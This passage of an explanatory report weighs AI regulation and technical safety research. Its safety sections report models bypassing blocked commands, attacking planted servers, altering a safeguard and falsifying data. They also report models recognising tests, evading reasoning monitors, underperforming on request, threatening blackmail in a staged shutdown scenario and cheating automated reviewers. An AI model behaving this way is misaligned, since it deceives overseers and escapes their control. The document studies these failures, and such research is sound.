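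Regulators are more likely to face a choice about timing. Let P be the probability of catastrophe at launch, r the share of that probability that safety work removes each year, and m the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, here 1/40 or 2.5%. In a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as:

r × P > m × (1 − P)

Suppose P, the risk of catastrophe, is 20% and safety work reduces it at a rate of 20% a year. Waiting then initially lowers P by about 4 percentage points a year, while the harm from delay is equivalent to about 2 points a year, so people should wait roughly three years, until P has fallen to 11%. If P starts at 5%, waiting lowers it by only 1 point a year and does harm equivalent to 2.4 points, so they should launch at once. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly.

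Bostrom's optimal delays get longer if people value the near future more than the distant future, or if they are averse to risk. They get shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Old and sick people have reason to prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people do. A breakthrough against ageing made without superintelligence would let everyone wait longer.

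In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. For many settings, the best plan is then to reach that capability quickly and pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. This counts against a low cap on compute, which would prevent both the system and the most useful safety work. It is much more consistent with requiring a wait after a large advance. But nobody has tested the assumption that safety progress speeds up once the system can be studied, and a company that already has the system would have strong reasons not to pause. Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

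In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicts that people will quote it loosely to justify speed. The reply there is that counting only existing people isolates one part of ethics and isn't an all-things-considered view. Extinction is a far greater loss if future generations also count, and Bostrom acknowledges that this could justify much longer delays.

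### Weighing growth against catastrophe

Economists have asked how much risk faster growth is worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The highest chance that society should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures this with a number γ:

utility = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

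Here c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, so even unlimited income has a limited value.

| γ | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | For 10% growth and half the death rate | For unlimited income at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2 or 3, values that economists often use, higher incomes alone justify only a small gamble. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because people would be risking their lives for more years of life. The case for hurrying therefore depends more on medical advances than on income growth.

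These figures treat the risk as fixed, although Jones notes that it may be best to delay while safety work is still lowering it. His numbers allow a rough estimate of the harm from such a delay. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so people should give up about 6% of their consumption permanently to avoid a 1% chance of extinction. Postponing the jump to 10% growth by a year leaves later incomes about 7% lower, which is as bad as a 1.2% chance of extinction. If AI would also have halved a yearly death rate of 1%, the delay also raises each person's chance of dying by half a percentage point.

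A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 1.7 percentage points, and a 90-day delay if it cuts that chance by about 0.4 points. Smaller reductions would be enough if extra income loses its value quickly. Houlden (2024), extending *The AI Dilemma*, adds that the case for accepting high risk weakens when the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious result because they add learning and irreversibility. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will cause a disaster, and each year without one makes a disaster seem less likely. If it does happen, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. An industry should adopt only when:

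yearly gain > chance of disaster that year × chance of being locked in × the loss if locked in

In the example, a disaster has an initial 20% chance of ever happening, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries could not switch back. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. The equations imply that only about 3% of industries should have adopted it after 20 years. If growth rises to 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when growth is faster.

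Some of these assumptions could easily be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If early use teaches people where the dangers are, trying the technology in a few industries may be better than waiting. Faster adoption can also be best if rules prevent misuse. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits the finding about faster growth to cases where the damage is large.

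Their model also concerns adoption, not training. It directly supports keeping AI out of the most hazardous uses until a set date, which they show can be better than leaving firms alone. It supports limits on training only if training is hard to reverse, for example because thieves can copy the finished weights.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, which spending could halve. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level averages 8.1%.

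However, in a third of those simulations the best amount is zero. Spending makes sense only when:

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is how much people would give to remove that risk, measured in years of GDP. In Jones's baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. Even a large danger therefore does not justify a costly rule unless the rule reduces the risk enough. Jones does not say how to divide the money between regulation and research.

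### If rivals keep going

If the United States stopped training larger models and China did not, Chinese developers would eventually overtake American ones. The most powerful systems would then come from companies that are beyond the reach of American rules and may be less careful. Amodei gives this as his first reason for rejecting a complete halt, although Common Dreams also quotes him as saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

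How strong this argument is depends on the size of the lead, and there is no agreed figure for that. One rough stand-in is the gap between the best closed models, which are mostly American, and the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Estimates of this gap from late 2025 range from three to eight months. The table compares that range with several delays, assuming the rival does not slow down.

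| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | 16% | 6% |
| Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | 47% | 18% |
| Amodei's proposed wait, shorter version | 60 days | 67% | 25% |
| Amodei's proposed wait, longer version | 90 days | All of it | 38% |
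| A one-year pause | 12 months | Four times the lead | One and a half times the lead |

Amodei's wait would recur after every large advance, so three waits of 90 days could use up even an eight-month lead. These estimates are upper limits, because some work continues during a wait and followers who catch up partly by copying the leader would also slow down somewhat. The United States also has far more computing power than China and can restrict China's supply of chips. Given these figures, a one-year national pause is still a serious risk, and a ban by one country is a larger one.

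A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety. If American companies race one another at full speed, an eight-month lead over China does not make their models safer. It is also unclear whether rivals would be less careful. American developers caused the worst known incidents of 2026, though they have also searched their records more thoroughly than most developers.

Some critics think that waiting periods short enough to preserve the lead are too short to make anyone safer. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, calls Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. If Yoon is right, one country cannot solve the problem alone, and competition becomes a reason for an agreement that includes China. A disclosure law avoids this dilemma because it uses so little of the lead.

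### Protection for the largest companies

Complying with a rule costs a small company a larger share of its budget. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year. That is 0.2% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, but 10% of the budget of a company that spends $100 million. The larger company might welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. Nobody appears to have published measurements of what the frontier AI laws have cost developers, so the size of this effect is a guess.

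High thresholds address most of the complaint about cost. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $120 million on the assumptions used earlier, and a company that can afford one can usually afford to document it. California's legislators also tried to protect small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that a late amendment limited SB 1047 to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, because critics expected cheaper computing to bring ever more companies under the bill. Unlike a threshold set only in FLOP, a dollar minimum keeps exempting cheap runs as the price of computing falls.

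High thresholds do less to protect new competitors when the rule requires a licence, because a new competitor has to cross the threshold to challenge the leaders. It must then wait for approval from officials who already know the established companies and may have worked for them. Fixed deadlines and published tests would reduce the established companies' advantage.

A cap can entrench the leaders in another way. If governments forbade training above 10^24 FLOP but let companies keep using their existing models, nobody could lawfully train a competitor to the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have. A fair cap would have to restrict those models too, or require their owners to share access. A cap above the largest existing run would instead let smaller companies catch up.

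### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the government's real purpose was to have the models disabled for everyone, and that it had used export controls to create a licensing regime.

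The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Officials feared the jailbreak would let unapproved users use Fable's powerful cyber capabilities. One official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The model would have to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

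The government may have had good reasons for the order, since waiting months for Congress to write a law would be reckless if a flaw let anyone use a powerful hacking tool. But Transformer points out that the order followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Anthropic could not have known beforehand which test to pass. Because the government was already in conflict with the company, outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a firm they disliked.

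Published criteria would let a company prepare and let a court ask whether officials had treated the company's competitors the same way. But companies can game criteria, and new dangers may fall outside them. A law could therefore keep an emergency power for unforeseen cases but make each order expire within weeks unless officials publish their evidence or show it to a judge. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let officials block dangerous models without setting binding safety standards, so its effect would depend heavily on how it defines "dangerous". A numerical cap leaves less room for favouritism, because officials only have to check whether a run exceeds it.

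The case also counts against leaving AI unregulated. The administration opposed licensing and had no specific legal power to withdraw models, yet it found a way to take two off the market. Officials had discretion even without a statute, and nobody had set limits on it.

### Bad rules and the case for a light touch

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that a government that acts too early may lock in poorly designed rules, while one that acts too late may no longer be able to act effectively. The 10^26 threshold shows how a rule can become outdated. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended that figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and Llama 3. No research had shown that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. California and New York now use the same figure in their laws.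 An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the rule, but companies could lobby to let a useful one lapse.

Companies can also shape a rule from the start, which is known as regulatory capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams quotes them as expecting case-by-case approval to let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points to a gap between Amodei's essays and Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic had promoted only one federal bill, its October draft, which is much weaker than the law Amodei now proposes. Bullock says he will change his mind if Anthropic puts significant resources behind a strong bill.

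The risk of regulatory capture can be an argument for strict rules or for modest ones. Westover and Sheffield want dangerous development to halt, because a halt leaves regulators fewer judgements for companies to influence. Supporters of lighter rules would rather limit the power that companies could capture. Sanders and Casar's pause would also be open to capture, because companies would lobby over when the new regulator was ready and the pause could end.

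Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for light-touch regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He expects members of the new Congress to favour heavy-handed regulation, but the president does not favour it and can veto their bills. He sees a chance for a law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. His argument is partly a forecast about what can pass, and the forecast would be wrong if Congress had the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

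Modest rules make the most sense while officials know little. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation for now may be to reduce uncertainty about the dangers, which disclosure and incident reports can do. Liability could then deal with much of the harm. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding companies liable after harm works better than restricting them in advance. A court can look at what happened instead of having to guess beforehand, as a regulator does.

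Liability deters companies least from the largest harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a risky technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Lawsuits increase that part, but only up to what the company can pay. Northmere, the invented company with revenue of $2 billion, could not compensate the victims of a pandemic that cost hundreds of billions. Once damages would bankrupt the company, any further damage costs its owners nothing, so lawsuits give them no further reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers can cover, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

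## What does technical safety research aim at, and how far has it come?

Delay makes AI safer only if researchers learn something in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the case for waiting depends on how much safety work reduces the risk each year, which nobody can yet measure. But researchers can measure progress on narrower problems, such as how often a model breaks its rules in a test or how hard its written reasoning is to monitor.

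### Training models to behave as intended

A developer usually writes down principles for how its models should behave, then trains the models on many examples of those principles in use. During reinforcement learning, it also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Training cannot cover every situation, so the developer relies on generalisation, meaning that the model behaves well in situations it was not trained on.

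OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training of this kind and compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the share of runs in which each model failed.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused command | Retrying or bypassing an action that an automatic reviewer has blocked | 5% | 0% |
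| Warnings | Looking for a way past a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted server outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left for other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Causing harm such as an unauthorised transaction | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Internal coding tasks | Doing something a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

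OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. OpenAI designed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face attack, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and says it did not build training exercises for it. These results are fairly good evidence that Astra's training carried over to new situations.

Some failures remain. The last row of the table comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy an urgent change, and Astra altered a safeguard that would have blocked the change. At that rate, a company that ran a million similar tasks a day would have about 630 such responses a day.

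The UK's AISI got a worse result in a related test. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The honeypot test also used difficult hacking tasks, but Astra never attacked the wrong target in it. A perfect score on one test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour on a slightly different one. A model that needs explicit limits is also risky because users rarely think of every limit in advance.

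### Evaluations that models recognise

Evaluations are the most practical line of research. A tester sets up a situation, runs a model through it many times and counts the results. Many teams can build tests in parallel, and they can use the same test to compare successive models. But the method depends on a model behaving in the test as it would in real use.

That assumption is getting weaker. Evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognises a test) rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records of real work.

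Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra and found that its reasoning mentioned being tested much more often, in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and the testing period was so short.

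OpenAI has partly addressed the concern that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When it left out the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also asked another model to tell simulated records from real ones. That model mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% that a perfect simulation would produce. But if a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, the first check doesn't exclude that task.

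Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI notes that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercise was simulated, and that the test overstates the danger if Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake. But a model that means to attack only fake targets could still attack a real one, because models can be wrong about which are fake, as Claude models were in Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests.

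### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and alert staff to signs of misconduct. The method works best on hard tasks, because a model that cannot solve a problem in one step has to write down the intermediate steps. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile" (Gizmodo, 2026).

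To measure how well it works, OpenAI has a monitor answer a question about what the model did, such as whether it cheated, and compares the answer with the truth. The score combines two rates:

monitorability = share of misconduct caught × share of proper conduct cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of proper conduct scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

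On this measure, Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra writes less and leaves out evidence that the monitor needs. The gap narrows when Astra writes at length. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI also tested how far models can control their own reasoning text. It used more than 13,000 tasks that combine an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to remove incriminating parts. OpenAI found that this ability grew during reinforcement learning and is still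 investigating why.

Monitoring still catches a great deal. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that could see both the model's actions and its reasoning missed almost nothing. The company's production system did less well because it ranks alerts to limit how often staff are called out, and Astra sometimes avoided the highest rank. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

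Deliberate underperformance is the hardest kind of misconduct to catch. If a model does a safety experiment badly on purpose, its actions look much like an honest failure, and only its reasoning would show the difference. Astra could underperform on request and evade even monitors designed to detect underperformance.

Between Sol and Astra, measured behaviour improved, but one of the main ways of checking it got worse. OpenAI gave more weight to the improvement, so it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" and treats monitoring as an additional layer. That ranking makes sense only if the evidence of alignment is good, and some of that evidence comes from reading the model's reasoning.

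### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability research could reveal information that does not appear in a model's written output. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The last step turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The lens estimates how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would affect the final one, averaged over 1,000 varied texts:

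J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in middle activation)

Because activations are lists of numbers, J is a large table of numbers. The researchers multiply a middle activation by J and then apply the model's usual last step. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from how the model uses an idea in one sentence.

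To test whether the words in the lens affect the model's reasoning or only accompany it, the researchers changed the activations and watched the answers. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although the word was not in the text. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. When they removed these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

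Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this scenario, but the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Suppressing them may have disturbed other parts of its reasoning, but this is the most direct evidence so far that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on recognising the test.

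The lens also showed words related to misconduct. During a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a file of performance scores, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even when its output looked normal.

But the tool misses a lot. It mainly finds ideas that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so it might never detect a harmful tendency that works like a habit, without deliberate reasoning. In the sabotage example, the researchers also already knew what was wrong with the model. A harder test would give auditors several models without telling them which had a hidden flaw, or whether any did.

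Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired it, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic chose the commentators, so their views can't replace other laboratories repeating the experiments. Anthropic has released code that lets others try the lens on open models.

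The same research led to a new training method, in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. This method could become useful, but it could also weaken the lens as a check. If developers train a model until words such as "honest" appear inside it, auditors learn less from finding them there.

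### Protecting the weights

Security research aims to prevent the theft of a model's weights, mainly through encryption, strict limits on who may use the files, and isolated computers. One simple defence is to limit outgoing network traffic from the machines that hold the weights. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, so copying them out at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days. That gives the company's staff time to notice, though it does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

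RAND's 2024 study of model theft set out five levels of security, the highest intended to resist the most capable states. Progress is hard to measure because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences and a theft may go unnoticed.

Security measures also slow research. OpenAI imposed its strictest safeguards on work with Astra and paused a significant number of jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. In related work, researchers are looking for ways to contain agents within the environments where developers train and test them.

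### Can AI systems do the research?

Much safety research consists of proposing a training method, trying it and checking for side effects. AI agents can now do some of this. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented work on using models to help supervise stronger ones.

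In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a more extensive test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct it in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the other four and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

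Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve results on all of them. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20%, while the ordinary average is 29%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

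The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and, in almost all cases, to open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

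The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so any valid improvement by the agents would have won. A fairer comparison would give humans the same chance to experiment, or judge the agents by their first proposals.

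The result matters more for the cost of routine experiments. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For problems that already have good benchmarks, researchers may therefore be more useful designing tests than suggesting fixes.

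In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. It raised that version's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve this score, which covers only the same ten failures.

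Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating by agents. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitoring caught.

A more serious problem arises when no benchmark can show whether a method works. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could go wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard for people to check, such as whether a set of experiments supports a claim that a new model is safe. Agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice,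 and developers would then release an unsafe model believing they had solved the problem. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers can stop if they know they have failed.

Chen and colleagues chose problems to avoid this difficulty. Their results therefore support giving agents problems that can be scored well, but are weak evidence that agents can solve the problems nobody knows how to score.

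### How experts order the work

The broadest expert statements mostly avoid ranking research areas. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It concentrates on work that competing companies and countries would all benefit from sharing. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 reviews evidence instead of setting priorities, and favours several layers of protection because each layer has gaps. AISI's research agenda likewise combines tests for dangerous capabilities with work on safeguards, control and alignment.

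In a 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, 53 specialists rated 105 research areas by importance and by how much progress extra funding could bring. Tests for dangerous capabilities and for deception ranked near the top. With so few specialists spread over so many areas, small differences in rank mean little. The answers also predate Astra, so they do not reflect its higher evaluation awareness or its less informative reasoning.

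People disagree most about whether to prefer quick, partial results or a slower attempt at real understanding. Supporters of behavioural tests point out that these already find problems and that many more researchers could usefully build them. Supporters of interpretability reply that no number of tests can rule out a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. The experiment with Sonnet 4.5 strengthens the case for interpretability, but it also shows the two methods working together, because the lens was useful only once researchers had a scenario to run.

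Others think the field defines the problem too narrowly. In *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), a discussion among four researchers, David Krueger of Cambridge University complained of a "huge bias" towards technical machine-learning research. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, suggested more technical work on verifying agreements, since many people in the field fear a race that would leave too little time for safety. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, thought researchers focused too much on single models and too little on interactions among many agents. The coordinated July attack has since made her point look stronger. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind wanted more concrete accounts of how things could go wrong, so that developers would know which test results should make them stop.

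### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. The method helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought in money for larger training runs.

A 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of models on general benchmarks into a single measure of capability, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the study called safetywashing. The finding shows that some tests do not distinguish progress on safety from progress in capabilities, but it does not show that safety research causes faster progress in capabilities.

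Researchers have since built tests that better separate safety from general capability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark from some of the same researchers, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, not whether those beliefs are correct, so a more knowledgeable model gains no automatic advantage. Chen and colleagues did not let their agents copy answers from stronger models, which makes it less likely that the improvements came from greater general skill. But they rejected only methods that reduced capability, and would have accepted one that increased it.

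Safety and capability do not seem to rise together in every respect. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and scores better on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but its reasoning is harder to monitor. The objection is therefore stronger against some kinds of research than others. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it a better product. Protecting its weights or reading its activations adds little that customers would pay for, although reading activations could also help developers find and fix weaknesses.

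Automated research strengthens the objection. A developer could take an agent that improves a model's honesty score and use it to improve the model's coding score just by changing the benchmark. Chen and colleagues worry that automation will help capability research more than safety research, because it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether a model can be trusted over days of independent work. But developers have strong commercial reasons to automate capability research whether or not anyone automates safety research, so safety researchers would probably fall further behind if they refused to use these tools.

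### Methods that companies do not use

Developers might not use even a good safety method, because most methods have drawbacks. OpenAI says monitoring Astra's use of software tools takes significant computing power. Trager argued in 2024 that safety improvements usually reduce the trade-off between safety and performance but don't remove it. Developers can then use a better method to make a model safer, or to release a more powerful one at the same level of risk.

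Krueger added that a developer could always do more testing, so the research itself sets no stopping point. A company that fears a rival's next release has a reason to stop testing early, even if everyone involved would prefer to be more careful.

Astra's design is an example of this pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model with looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's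 greater control over its reasoning text, but its tests cannot show what competitors will do with the technique.

Developers do sometimes make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security rules, and it says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It left the details for later. A company can also easily loosen a limit it set for itself when a competitor is about to overtake it.

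### What would count as success

The clearest sign of success would be an accurate forecast of a model's behavior. Before training a new model, a developer would publish the methods it planned to use and predict how often the finished model would break its rules in various situations. Outside testers would then check the predictions, using scenarios the developer had not seen and the model could not tell from real use. If the forecasts proved accurate for several generations of models, people would have a reason to trust the forecast for the next one.

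Testing alone cannot provide that confidence for rare disasters. If a model never fails in n independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. In OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks, neither model took an action that the monitor judged to be part of a broader misaligned plan, so the true rate for such tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 55 such actions daily. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would take three billion trials, and even those would be misleading if the model recognised them as tests. For failures that could cause a catastrophe, researchers also need to understand why a model behaves well, which is the main reason to pursue interpretability despite its present limits.

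No published result shows that a more capable successor will be safe. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on larger models, but they trained those models afresh. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now add many new abilities. OpenAI, with full access to Astra and its training records, is still investigating why the model became so much better at controlling its written reasoning. A developer that cannot explain such a change afterwards cannot rule out a similar one in its next model. Each new model therefore needs its own evidence of safety, and much of that evidence can come only after the model exists.

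## Do rules and research depend on each other?

If each new model needs its own evidence of safety, developers need time to collect that evidence and a reason to act on it, and rules can provide both. People still often treat rules and research as rivals because they compete for the same donors, staff and political attention. In their effect on risk, they are sometimes substitutes, where progress on one makes the other less urgent, and sometimes complements, where progress on one makes the other more valuable.

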